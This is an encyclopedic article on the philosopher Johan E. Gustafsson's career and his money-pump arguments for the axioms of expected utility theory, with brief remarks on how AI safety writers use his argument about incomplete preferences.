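# Johan E. Gustafsson: career and work in decision theory, population ethics and personal identity

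## Training, academic posts and the basic ideas of his field

Johan E. Gustafsson is a professor of philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin. He works on decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose, and on ethics, political philosophy and metaphysics. Philosophers know him best for *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book in which he argues that people whose preferences break the basic rules of decision theory could end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

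Students of decision theory read the book as a guide to those rules. For instance, its first ten pages and parts of a later chapter make up *Reading Assignment 5* at the University of Washington. People who work on AI safety also read it, but for a different purpose. Philosophers generally use arguments like Gustafsson's to conclude that rationality requires an agent to satisfy some rule. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, people in AI safety instead predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the rule.

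### Career

Gustafsson was a doctoral student at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm from 2007 to 2011, according to his staff page at the University of York. He completed a licentiate thesis, *Essays on Value, Preference, and Freedom*, in 2009 (the licentiate is a Swedish research degree roughly halfway to a doctorate) and his doctoral thesis, *Preference and Choice*, in 2011. Both are more abstract than the many theses in *Dissertations*, the KTH philosophy division's list, that concern practical risks such as those from radiation, road traffic and industrial chemicals.

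He then went to Paris as a postdoctoral researcher at the Fondation Maison des sciences de l'homme (FMSH), a foundation for the social sciences, and in 2013 became a lecturer at York. For years he combined York with posts in Sweden. His profile at the Institute for Futures Studies, a research institute in Stockholm, lists him as a lecturer at York, a senior lecturer at the University of Gothenburg, and a participant in the institute's project on climate ethics and future generations. The profile seems to date from about 2018, since it lists a paper published that year as forthcoming. The title page of *Money-Pump Arguments* lists York, Gothenburg and the institute under his name.

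His connection with Texas began before the professorship. The Population Wellbeing Initiative at Austin brings together economists, demographers and philosophers under the economist Dean Spears. Its staff list, the University of Texas at Austin's *People*, describes Gustafsson as a research scientist there, a senior research fellow at York, and a docent (a Swedish title close to associate professor) at Gothenburg and the Institute for Futures Studies. That entry is out of date and was probably written in 2022, since several other entries mention jobs due to start that autumn.

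Gustafsson is now Professor of Philosophy at Austin, according to the newer sources. In August 2025, the philosophy blog Leiter Reports announced in *Gustafsson from York to Texas* (2025) that he had accepted the post, starting in 2025–26, after being a senior lecturer at York. The contributors' notes in Filosofisk tidskrift's *Notiser* (2026), from the Swedish journal's first issue of that year, give him the same title. By July 2026, his page in the University of York's research database, *Johan Gustafsson*, listed him under "Former affiliations".

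### Published work

PhilArchive, an open repository for philosophy, lists some fifty works under his name. The early ones grew out of the theses, and the five essays in *Preference and Choice* give a fair idea of their range. One defends ratificationism, the view that you should pick only an option that you would still favour on the supposition that you had decided on it. Philosophers developed this view for puzzles in which someone has predicted your choice in advance. Another essay concerns money pumps, the subject of the later book. Two more deal with preference itself and include a proposal to describe preferences through "swaps", transfers from one alternative to another, to make room for attitudes that the usual categories leave out.

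The last essay proposes a measure of freedom of choice. It is based on how much a possible alternative, picked at random, differs from the most similar alternative actually on offer. The smaller this difference is on average, the more freedom of choice a person has. Gustafsson later rejected a common reason for wanting such a measure. In a 2020 paper, which he summarises on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he argued that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake. He set out five conditions that each look plausible if it does have such value, and gave a case in which they cannot all hold.

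From the mid-2010s he published more widely across ethics and metaphysics. White Rose Research Online, a repository that York shares with other universities, has eleven of his articles from 2017 to 2020, on subjects including free will, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, John Rawls's theory of justice, and what makes someone the same person over time.

Gustafsson wrote much of this work alone, but he has a few recurring co-authors. He and Wlodek Rabinowicz published *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* in 2020. Martin Peterson, who received his own doctorate from KTH in 2003, wrote a paper with him in 2012 and edits the Cambridge series in which *Money-Pump Arguments* appeared. Spears is a co-author in economics, and RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists a 2023 defence of utilitarianism by Gustafsson, Spears and Stéphane Zuber. Gustafsson has also written with Kacper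 Kowalczyk and with Petra Kosonen, who came to the Texas group as a postdoctoral fellow.

### Preferences over prospects

Most of Gustafsson's arguments, in ethics as well as decision theory, use the same few concepts. The most basic is the relation "X is at least as preferred as Y", written X ≿ Y. An agent prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. The agent is indifferent between them, written X ~ Y, when both hold. If neither holds, there is a preferential gap between X and Y, which means the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

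An agent with a preferential gap between two options prefers neither, as does an agent who is indifferent between them. The small-improvement argument, which Gustafsson examined in both theses, shows how the two cases differ. Suppose you are choosing between a career in law and a career in music and prefer neither. The legal salary then rises by a dollar a year. You prefer law with the extra dollar to law without it, but you still don't prefer it to music. If you had been indifferent at the start, the extra dollar should have made you prefer law to music. So you were not indifferent but had a preferential gap between the two careers.

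*Essays on Value, Preference, and Freedom* describes this as the argument that people usually consider the most powerful against comparability, the view that rationality always requires either a preference one way or the other or indifference. Gustafsson allowed that there may be reasons to believe each premise separately, but argued that these reasons conflict and so give us no reason to believe all the premises together. He continued to work on whether a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences, and this is the part of his work that matters most to the debates about AI.

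Choices usually involve risk, so the theory needs a way to describe risky options. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If you care about having earned your money honestly, "rich by honest work" and "rich by fraud" are different final outcomes, even with the same bank balance. A prospect is a probability distribution over possible final outcomes, such as a 60% chance of one and a 40% chance of another. A sure prospect has only one possible outcome.

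### Expected Utility Theory and its axioms

Expected Utility Theory is the standard account of how a rational agent ranks prospects. According to the theory, there is a function u that assigns a real number, a utility, to each final outcome, such that for all prospects X and Y:

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o)

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X, and each sum runs over all possible outcomes. To rank prospects, one multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results for each prospect, and compares the totals.

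Suppose an applicant assigns a utility of 10 to a job in Stockholm, 7 to a job in York and 0 to unemployment. She has a firm offer from York, but it will lapse before Stockholm decides. If her chance of getting the Stockholm job is 60%, holding out for it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so she should prefer York. At 80%, the expected utility is 8, so she should prefer to hold out. At exactly 70%, she should be indifferent.

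The theory can derive these utilities from the applicant's preferences, without first measuring happiness. If the best outcome has a utility of 10 and the worst 0, and she is indifferent between York for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then York has a utility of 7. Utilities in this sense represent preferences among gambles. The choice of 10 and 0 as endpoints is arbitrary.

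This works only if the agent's preferences hang together in the right way, and the axioms of the theory state what that way is. Gustafsson works with four:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. This rules out preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: the relation carries over from one pair to the next, so an agent for whom X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z must also have X ≿ Z.
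- Independence: an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble that yields X or else some third prospect Z to one that yields Y or else Z, as long as Z is equally likely in both gambles.
- Continuity: if X is preferred to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is preferred to Y, and Y is preferred to some other lottery between X and Z.

The job applicant illustrates Continuity. She prefers Stockholm to York and York to unemployment. She would give up York for an 80% chance of Stockholm and a 20% chance of unemployment, but not if the chance of Stockholm were only 60%. An agent who refused every gamble with any chance of unemployment would violate the axiom.

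The argument for Independence is different. Suppose you prefer X to Y and must choose between them before a coin toss that decides whether you get your choice or Z. If you get Z, your choice made no difference. If you don't, you get what you chose, and you would rather have X. So it seems you should choose X even before the toss.

The four axioms together entail Expected Utility Theory for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes; prospects with infinitely many outcomes need a further condition. Economists and mathematicians proved this long ago, and Gustafsson cites several of the proofs. Utility does not appear in any of the axioms, and an agent could satisfy all of them while wanting almost anything. The proofs do not show whether a rational agent has to satisfy the axioms. Gustafsson takes up that question in the book, axiom by axiom, and admits that for Continuity he has only something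 close to a money-pump argument.

### Money pumps and sourings

A money pump is a series of choices in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. To argue from a money pump that rationality requires some axiom, Gustafsson has to describe a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent who breaks the axiom pays in this way, despite knowing beforehand what choices were coming. The agent must know this because someone who loses money to a swindler with better information may only have been unlucky, and the loss would not show that anything was wrong with that person's preferences.

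Gustafsson opens the book with an example he traces to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. A university dean has three contracts to offer: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). You hold A. You prefer A to B and B to C, because in each case the rank is higher and the salary only slightly lower. But you prefer C to A, because the difference in salary is then large enough to outweigh rank. So you pay the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. You now hold A again but have $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

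Preferences like these are cyclic: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. No utility function can represent them, since it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. Yet they need not be silly. Gustafsson's other example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in each of those pairs she prefers the cup with less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth.

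In the standard version of the argument, only the last trade requires a payment. The coffee drinker swaps one lump for three, then three for two, at no charge, and is then offered the one-lump cup back for a small payment. Getting the cup back on those terms is a souring of having it for free. A souring of a prospect A, written A−, is just like A except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, such as having a dollar less. (A sweetening is the reverse.) The coffee drinker prefers A (one lump) to B (two lumps), and Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin. So there should be some souring small enough that A ≻ A− ≻ B. She takes the last trade and finishes with A− when she could have kept A.

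Without that assumption, she could escape by refusing ever to pay for what she prefers. What she gives up can be money or anything else she cares about. Gustafsson points out that losing money freely is not irrational if you don't care about having it.

The classic money pump also works only on cyclic preferences, but preferences can violate Transitivity without being cyclic. For example, someone might be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, and yet prefer A to C. Gustafsson's first paper on money pumps, published in 2010, extended the argument to such cases. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin responded with a note, *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012), in which he called Gustafsson's attempt the most interesting to date.

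A more basic difficulty is that an agent who foresees all three trades can work out where they lead and turn one down. Gustafsson accepts this and does not find the standard money pump very convincing. His case depends on other pumps that still work on an agent who looks ahead.

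## Exploitation arguments for consistent preferences

The professor in the opening story of *Money-Pump Arguments* loses $60 to the dean because she treats each trade as if it were the only one. The objection that she could look ahead and stop trading in time goes back to a 1986 paper by the philosopher Frederic Schick.

In the standard version, the professor pays only for the last trade. She holds the full professorship (A) and knows that the dean will offer to swap it for the assistant professorship (C), then C for the associate professorship (B), and finally B plus a small payment for A. The last trade would leave her with A−, which is A minus the payment. As before, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she also prefers A− to B.

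Backward induction means predicting your later choices and using those predictions to make earlier ones, so she begins with the last offer. If she held B, she would pay to get A back. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A−, while refusing it would leave her with C. She prefers C to A−, so she would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between C and A, and she prefers C. She makes one trade and becomes an assistant professor without paying anything.

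The prediction about the last offer depends on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on options she has already passed up. If the professor is holding B, it makes no difference that she once had A for free. That loss is a sunk cost, and she only has to decide whether she prefers A− to B.

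### The Upfront Money Pump

Wlodek Rabinowicz had once argued that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences from money pumps. In the autumn of 1997, he discovered a money pump that works on people who look ahead. The exploiter makes up to three offers, repeating any that the agent refuses. An agent who reasons by backward induction accepts all three and ends up paying for what she had at the start.

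The weak point of this pump is that the agent has to assume she would choose rationally after refusing the first offer. By the standards of backward induction, refusing is already a mistake, and someone who has made one mistake might well expect to make another. If she expects that, her calculation of what would happen after refusing can come out differently.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz solved this problem in their 2020 paper with a simpler scheme, the Upfront Money Pump. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A, with no further offers, for a small payment. If she refuses, he offers her B in exchange for A. If she refuses that too, he offers her C in exchange for A. The offers stop once she accepts one.

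| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay to keep A | A− | B, through offer 2 | Accept, since she prefers A− to B |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | C, through offer 3 | Accept, since she prefers B to C |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | Accept, since she prefers C to A |

She works from the bottom row up. At the third offer she would take C. Refusing the second offer would therefore get her C, and she prefers B, so she would accept the second offer. This means that refusing the first offer would get her B. She prefers A−, so she accepts the first offer and pays the dean for a contract she already had.

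In this pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series of offers. The agent therefore only has to be rational, and expect to stay rational, at points she can reach without making a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove this by contradiction. Suppose she could reach the third offer without making a mistake. Then at the second offer she would expect to take C at the third, so refusing B would be a mistake. So if she can reach the second offer rationally, she will take B there. But then she should have preferred A− at the first offer, so refusing it was a mistake and her only rational choice is to pay at once.

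Longer cycles only require more offers. The exploiter can also repeat the same cycle many times, as long as a one-cent difference never changes the agent's preferences. If the exploiter plans about a hundred million offers, the agent would pay over $1,000,000 at the first one to keep what she has.

In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (2024), Gustafsson restated the argument, calling the scheme a "wealth pump" because "money" has two syllables. He remarked that the point had not quite caught on, citing recent work by Sergio Tenenbaum and Johann Frick as examples.

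In 2017, Arif Ahmed suggested a different way to avoid exploitation, known as self-regulation. The agent avoids, where she can, any option that might lead to a result she would not have picked from all the available results at once. She would never pick A− when A is available, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction applies to her as well. He also describes a pump in which self-regulation does not help. The agent holds a ticket with an equal chance of A, B or C. After the draw, the exploiter will offer to swap A for C, B for A, or C for B, for two small fees in each case, and she would accept. Overall, she would then have the same chances as before, minus two fees. So she pays one fee at the start to avoid the later offer. Whether she pays one fee or two, she does worse than if she had kept the ticket and paid nothing, so self-regulation cannot favour either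 course over the other.

The Upfront Money Pump does not work on a short-sighted professor, who would refuse to pay for what she already has, refuse B because she prefers A, and then take C for free. The standard pump works on her but not on someone with foresight, so an exploiter would need to know which kind of person he was facing.

Gustafsson's article "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated" appeared in *Mind* in April 2025. As the title indicates, it offers one money pump for several kinds of agent. Myopic agents judge each choice in isolation. Naive agents choose the best overall plan without asking whether they will stick to it. Sophisticated agents, in the usual sense of the term, use backward induction. Futility Closet's *Express* (2025) reproduces the article's picture of a cyclic ranking, an impossible staircase on which A looks higher than B,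 B higher than C, and C higher than A.

### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

If the coffee drinker cared only about taste, her preferences would violate Transitivity without forming a cycle. She would be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but would prefer three to one. The Upfront Money Pump wouldn't work on her, because it requires a strict preference at every step.

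One remedy is to break the ties by making some options slightly worse. This assumes that if she is indifferent between two cups, a small charge for one of them will make her prefer the other. But that is part of what Gustafsson wants to prove. Someone who rejects Transitivity might be indifferent between a trip to Austin and a trip to Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar more.

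His 2010 article in *Dialectica* therefore took another route and turned the options into gambles. Suppose a wheel can stop on red, blue or green, and the coffee drinker gets the number of lumps shown:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Three | One | Two |
| Gamble 2 | One | Two | Three |
| Gamble 3 | Two | Three | One |

She prefers Gamble 1's outcome to Gamble 2's on red and is indifferent between their outcomes on blue and green. Gamble 1 is therefore never worse for her and sometimes better, so she should prefer it. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 3 and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1. Her preferences form a cycle, which an exploiter can use.

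Mongin raised two problems about applying the dominance principle behind these comparisons, though he did not question the principle itself. The milder one is that the coffee drinker may give one of the colours zero probability. If she is sure that the wheel will not stop on red, she has no reason to prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, so her preferences no longer form a cycle. Gustafsson had stipulated that every state has some positive probability. Mongin replied that the probabilities depend on the agent's own beliefs, and that she is free to disbelieve whatever the theorist tells her about the wheel.

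The deeper problem is that preferences can depend on which event occurs. Mongin imagines a rock climber choosing between three mountains for next year: Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061). He will find them all equally dull if he is in excellent shape by then, and equally horrendous if he is in poor shape. He prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is in fair shape, and even then he is indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of the others. Gambles that depend on his fitness therefore give him only one strict preference, but a cycle needs at least three. Basing the gambles on a coloured wheel instead doesn't remove his uncertainty about his fitness. Mongin concluded that the argument was valid but limited in scope.

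The later book's framework seems to weaken both objections. Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which the preferences lead to exploitation, so it is enough that the agent could give every colour some probability. A final outcome in the book also includes everything the agent cares about. "Mont Blanc in fair shape" and "Mont Blanc in excellent shape" would then be different outcomes, and the gambles could use only the first kind. This requires such gambles to be possible, which Gustafsson himself calls a substantial assumption. The book's case for Transitivity also relies on his more disputed argument for Completeness, which he needs to rule out preferential gaps.

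### Independence and the Allais paradox

An agent violates Independence when an irrelevant chance of something else changes her preference between two options. Suppose you prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because you don't want to risk getting nothing. But you also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because you risk getting nothing either way. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing added to both options.

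Now suppose you hold a ticket that gives you a two-in-three chance of reaching a second round, where you have an even chance of $3 million. An exploiter makes you an offer:

```
Opening offer
├── Pay a small fee, and the offers end
│     ├── 2/3: an even chance of $3M, minus the fee
│     └── 1/3: nothing, minus the fee
└── Refuse
      ├── 2/3: a second offer
      │     ├── swap: $1M for certain
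      │     └── keep: an even chance of $3M
      └── 1/3: nothing
```

If you reached the second offer, you would take the certain million. Refusing the first offer would therefore give you a two-in-three chance of $1 million. You prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after a small fee, so you pay it. But you could have had the same chance for free by refusing both offers.

The most famous objection to Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais and involves four gambles:

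| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because its prize is much larger and the chance of winning is nearly the same. No utility function fits both preferences. Within each pair, both gambles have the same outcome in the 89% column, so it cancels out. The first preference then requires 0.11 · u($1M) to be greater than 0.10 · u($5M) + 0.01 · u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

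The pump in the diagram may not work against people with Allais's preferences. It requires a preference between the two options on their own, which here are $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and these people need not have one. Gustafsson (2020) therefore defended a variant of the axiom in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. Under this variant, changing the part that two gambles have in common must not reverse your preference between them.

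Suppose you toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, you choose between Gamble 2 for free and Gamble 1 for a small fee. If it lands tails, you choose between Gamble 3 for free and Gamble 4 for a small fee. If you have Allais's preferences, you pay in both cases. Before the toss, this plan gives you a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, always minus the fee. The plan of never paying gives you the same chances without the fee. You therefore carry out a plan that you yourself consider worse by following your preferences at each choice.

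The book turns this into a money pump. You start with a ticket for Gamble 2 on heads and Gamble 3 on tails, and you know that after the toss the exploiter will offer you the gamble you prefer for two small fees. Since you would accept, you pay one fee at the start to make him go away. A similar argument applies to people's preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds, which Daniel Ellsberg described.

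The comparison between the two plans uses a principle that even cautious people can accept, since each possible result of the plan with fees has an equally likely counterpart in the free plan that is better by the amount of the fee. Gustafsson notes that Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's preferences, accepts a stronger principle of this kind. Defenders of these preferences who share her view therefore have to reject something else, most obviously Decision-Tree Separability. Someone who rejects it could decide before the toss never to pay, and then keep to that plan. Gustafsson rejects this approach, which is called resolute choice.

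Expected Utility Theory needs a stronger form of Independence than either of these arguments supports. It must also rule out the preferences of someone who prefers A to B but becomes indifferent once both come with the same added chance of C. Gustafsson handles this case by making A slightly worse. She still prefers this worse version, A−, to B, but the loss breaks the tie between the gambles, so she now prefers the gamble containing B to the one containing A−. The pump in the diagram exploits this reversal. This step uses Transitivity, Completeness and another dominance principle, so the case for the full theory is weaker than the case against Allais's preferences.

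### Continuity and endless trades

Gustafsson claims only an "almost" money-pump argument for Continuity. Suppose you prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. You now hold a gamble that will almost certainly give you two bars but might kill you. You would pay a certain fixed amount to remove the risk, whether it was one in a thousand or one in a trillion. An exploiter can therefore collect that amount for removing a risk as small as he likes. This is not quite a money pump because you get something for your money, rather than paying for what you could have kept for free.

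Gustafsson needs an extra principle to condemn this, and he concedes that it may be less plausible than the one behind his other pumps, but he can't do without it. Citing unpublished work by Kacper Kowalczyk, he describes a rule that compares prospects by their chance of the worst outcome and looks at the next-worst only to break ties. Someone who followed this rule would violate Continuity but satisfy the other three axioms, and no pump could impose a sure loss on her. Gustafsson also grants that the argument is compelling only if the agent has no infinitely strong preferences that rationality allows. Many people would say that their preference for staying alive is one. He replies that such a person should pay any finite price for any reduction in the risk of death, however small, which seems fanatical.

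A more general objection is that money pumps prove too much. Someone could be given an endless series of offers, each of which adds a little to their money. They could stop at any time and keep what they have, but if they accepted every offer, they would have to give it all back and pay a bit extra. Each offer looks worth accepting to anyone who prefers more money to less, so this preference can lead to a loss, yet nobody thinks it is irrational.

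Gustafsson answers with backward induction. Suppose rationality required you to accept every offer. You would foresee at the start that you were going to accept them all and lose money, so you should refuse the first one, which contradicts the supposition. A similar argument shows that accepting them all is not even permissible.

Gustafsson only sketches an answer to the harder question of what you should do instead. Perhaps you should walk away with what you had at the start, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary and you would see no reason to stop when you got there. But wherever you stop, you pass up money you could have had. Gustafsson therefore can't treat passing up a sure gain as a sign of irrationality. He has to base his argument on exploitation, in which someone else gets your money and risks nothing.

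### A fault in the preferences

Gustafsson grants that paying at the first offer of the Upfront Money Pump seems rational given the professor's preferences, since she can't make her later self turn down C. But only the cycle in her preferences prevents her from keeping A, so he concludes that the fault lies in that cycle.

Gustafsson assumes that rationality does not depend on luck, so if a combination of preferences would force you to choose irrationally in some possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. The argument therefore applies even if she is unlikely ever to meet such a dean. He does not claim that cyclic preferences are bad for the people who have them, since those people may never lose any money.

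The professor could also redescribe her options, saying that A− when she could have kept A for free is a different outcome from plain A−, and that she likes it less than B. Gustafsson replies that if any difference could make two outcomes distinct, no series of choices would ever break a rule of rationality. He treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and argues that it requires indifference to whether you once had a better option. He acknowledges that this claim about what a person may reasonably care about goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice.

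In a 2013 article he had tried to do without a series of trades. If the dean offers all three contracts at once, the professor will regret any choice she makes, because there is always another contract that she prefers. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, replied that objections parallel to the old ones apply to this version.

Rabinowicz, who found the first money pump that works against people with foresight, accepted that people with cyclic preferences can be exploited but doubted that this makes them irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left this question out of their joint paper, saying it would need its own paper.

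## The argument against incomplete preferences and its use in debates about AI

An exploiter can lead someone with cyclic preferences through a series of trades because she prefers each option she is offered to the one she has. If she instead has a preferential gap between two options, she prefers neither, so the exploiter can't count on her to trade. Gustafsson therefore needs extra assumptions to show that gaps are irrational, and most of the dispute is about those assumptions.

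### Apples and oranges

Suppose you have a preferential gap between an apple (A) and an orange (B). You prefer a free apple to one that costs ten cents (A−), but as with the careers in law and music, this small change doesn't give you a preference between A− and B. If you had been indifferent between A and B, the ten cents would have made you prefer the orange.

Without this difference, Completeness would have no practical importance. Gustafsson points out that if someone who satisfies Expected Utility Theory had gaps in place of all her indifference, she would be no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap survives at least some small loss on one side, and treats any gap that closes at the slightest loss as indifference. He also assumes that if a gap survives a small loss on one side, it also survives a small loss on the other. If you are too perplexed for ten cents off the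 apple to matter, ten cents off the orange shouldn't matter either.

For Gustafsson, a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if you were to compare them. Completeness therefore doesn't require you to have thought about every pair of options, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without having every sum stored. You have a gap, and so violate Completeness, only if you would fail to rank the apple and the orange even if you compared them.

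### The precaution premise

The simplest pump against gaps comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. You hold the apple. An exploiter offers you the orange for it, and then offers you the apple back for the orange and ten cents. You have no preference against either trade, so you might accept both and end up with A− when you could have kept A. But you might also stop after the first trade, having only swapped one fruit for another, so the pump doesn't force you to be exploited.

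Gustafsson argues that if you make both trades, the first was the mistake, and that making it is a mistake even if you then keep the orange. He generalises this into a premise about precaution, which applies when you can either take X now or go on to choose between Y and a slightly worse version of X. According to the premise, you should take X now if you don't prefer Y to that worse version.

Gustafsson derives this premise from four principles:

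- The Irrationality of Single Sourings: if you know what choices are coming, it is irrational to pass up X and then pick the worse version of it.
- The Principle of Rational Decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational and your beliefs and preferences are not at fault, at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Decision-Tree Separability: options you have already passed up don't affect whether your present choice is rational.
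- The Principle of Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational now doesn't depend on what you will in fact choose later, though it may depend on what you expect to choose.

Suppose you make both fruit trades. By the first principle, the series is irrational, so by the second, one of the trades is irrational. It can't be the last one, because by then you can no longer keep A for free, and you don't prefer B to A−. So giving up the apple was irrational. By the fourth principle, giving it up would have been just as irrational if you had then kept the orange.

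In 2012, Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample to the Principle of Rational Decomposition that treats a person with gaps in their preferences as undecided between several complete rankings. On one of your two rankings, the orange is better than the apple at either price, and on the other it is worse than both. The first trade is acceptable on one ranking and the second trade on the other, but the two trades together are bad on both. Each choice would then be rational, but the series would be irrational. Gustafsson replies that the irrationality of the series would never guide you away from completing it, because you can only make one choice at a time.

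The premise is odder when you know what you will do later. If you always settle such ties in favour of the orange and are certain you will do so again, trading away the apple carries no risk, yet the premise still forbids it. Gustafsson answers that his derivation makes no assumptions about your beliefs, so your certainty doesn't weaken it. He suspects that people who find this puzzling think it would be irrational to break their usual rule at the later choice, a view that conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

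### The Precaution Money Pump

With this premise, Gustafsson can build a money pump that forces you to pay. You hold the apple, and the exploiter announces up to four offers, which stop as soon as you accept one. A−− is the apple minus 20 cents, and B− is the orange minus 10 cents.

| Offer | If you accept | If you refuse | Your choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay 10 cents to keep the apple | A− | A−− or B, through the later offers | Accept, as a precaution against A−− |
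| 2. Pay 20 cents to keep the apple | A−− | B, through offer 3 | Either |
| 3. Swap the apple for the orange | B | A or B−, through offer 4 | Accept, as a precaution against B− |
| 4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay 10 cents | B− | A | Either |

The reasoning again starts at the fourth offer, where you have a gap between A and B−, so you might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave you with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't get you anything you prefer to B, so you would accept the orange. The second offer is then a choice between A−− and B, and you might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave you with A−−, which is worse than A−, and couldn't get you anything you prefer to A−. So you pay ten cents at once for an apple you could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

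As with the Upfront Money Pump, Gustafsson avoids assuming that you would choose rationally after making a mistake. Suppose you could reach the fourth offer without making a mistake. Then refusing the third offer would have been a mistake, because of the risk of B−, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead you could reach the third offer without a mistake. You would take the orange there, which makes both choices at the second offer reasonable, so refusing the first offer would have been a mistake because of the risk of A−−. The only remaining possibility is that you could reach the second offer without a mistake, but not the third. You would then have to accept A−− after refusing the better A−, which is also a mistake.

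As with cyclic preferences, the exploiter can demand a large sum at the start by planning many repetitions, provided that small differences in money don't affect your preferences or preferential gaps.

### Why the other axioms depend on Completeness

Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, the full version of Independence, and Continuity all rely on Completeness, and the argument for Continuity relies on the other two axioms as well. Without Completeness, he couldn't rule out someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. His argument for Completeness uses none of the other axioms. Well before the book, he argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2015) that the money-pump argument for Transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences.

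Gustafsson defends a weaker condition, Strong Acyclicity, without assuming Completeness. It says that if you rank some options in a loop, each at least as preferred as the next, none of these preferences can be strict. This still rules out cyclic preferences like those of the professor with three contracts. But it allows gaps, so it isn't enough to establish Expected Utility Theory.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, concede that pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best pumps against cycles. They think it far from clear that rationality permits gaps, but most of their paper concerns what follows if it does. Suppose you can't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a poet, and a coin toss will decide which you get:

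| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Lawyer | Poet |
| Gamble 2 | Poet, plus $1 a year | Lawyer, plus $1 a year |

However the coin lands, you won't prefer Gamble 2's result to Gamble 1's, because an extra dollar isn't enough to make you prefer one career to the other. Some philosophers conclude that you needn't prefer Gamble 2. Francis and Gustafsson argue that you must, because it gives you the same chance of each career with more money. Both gambles offer the same chance of fulfilment from poetry, and the second pays more. So even someone with incomplete preferences would have to follow some rules about risk.

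Gustafsson also returned to the axiom itself in 2025, with "A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness" in the journal *Theory and Decision*.

### Remembering what you turned down

The best-known reply to the Precaution Money Pump in writing on AI comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In 2023 he proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

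Under that policy, if you refuse A− at the first offer, you can't accept A−− at the second, because it is worse than what you refused. At the third offer you may take the orange or refuse it. If you refuse it, you can't take B− at the fourth offer, so you keep the apple. Refusing the first offer therefore gets you A or B without paying. Since you prefer A to A− and don't prefer A− to B, you have a good reason to refuse the first offer and none to accept it. Even a cautious agent would now refuse, because there is no longer a risk of ending up with A−−.

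The policy also never makes you act against a preference, provided that your strict preferences are transitive and you know what offers are coming. Suppose it made you take Z when you preferred Y. It would do so only because Y is worse than some option X that you turned down earlier. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. You would then have foreseen that every option ahead was worse than X, so you would have taken X and never faced the choice between Y and Z.

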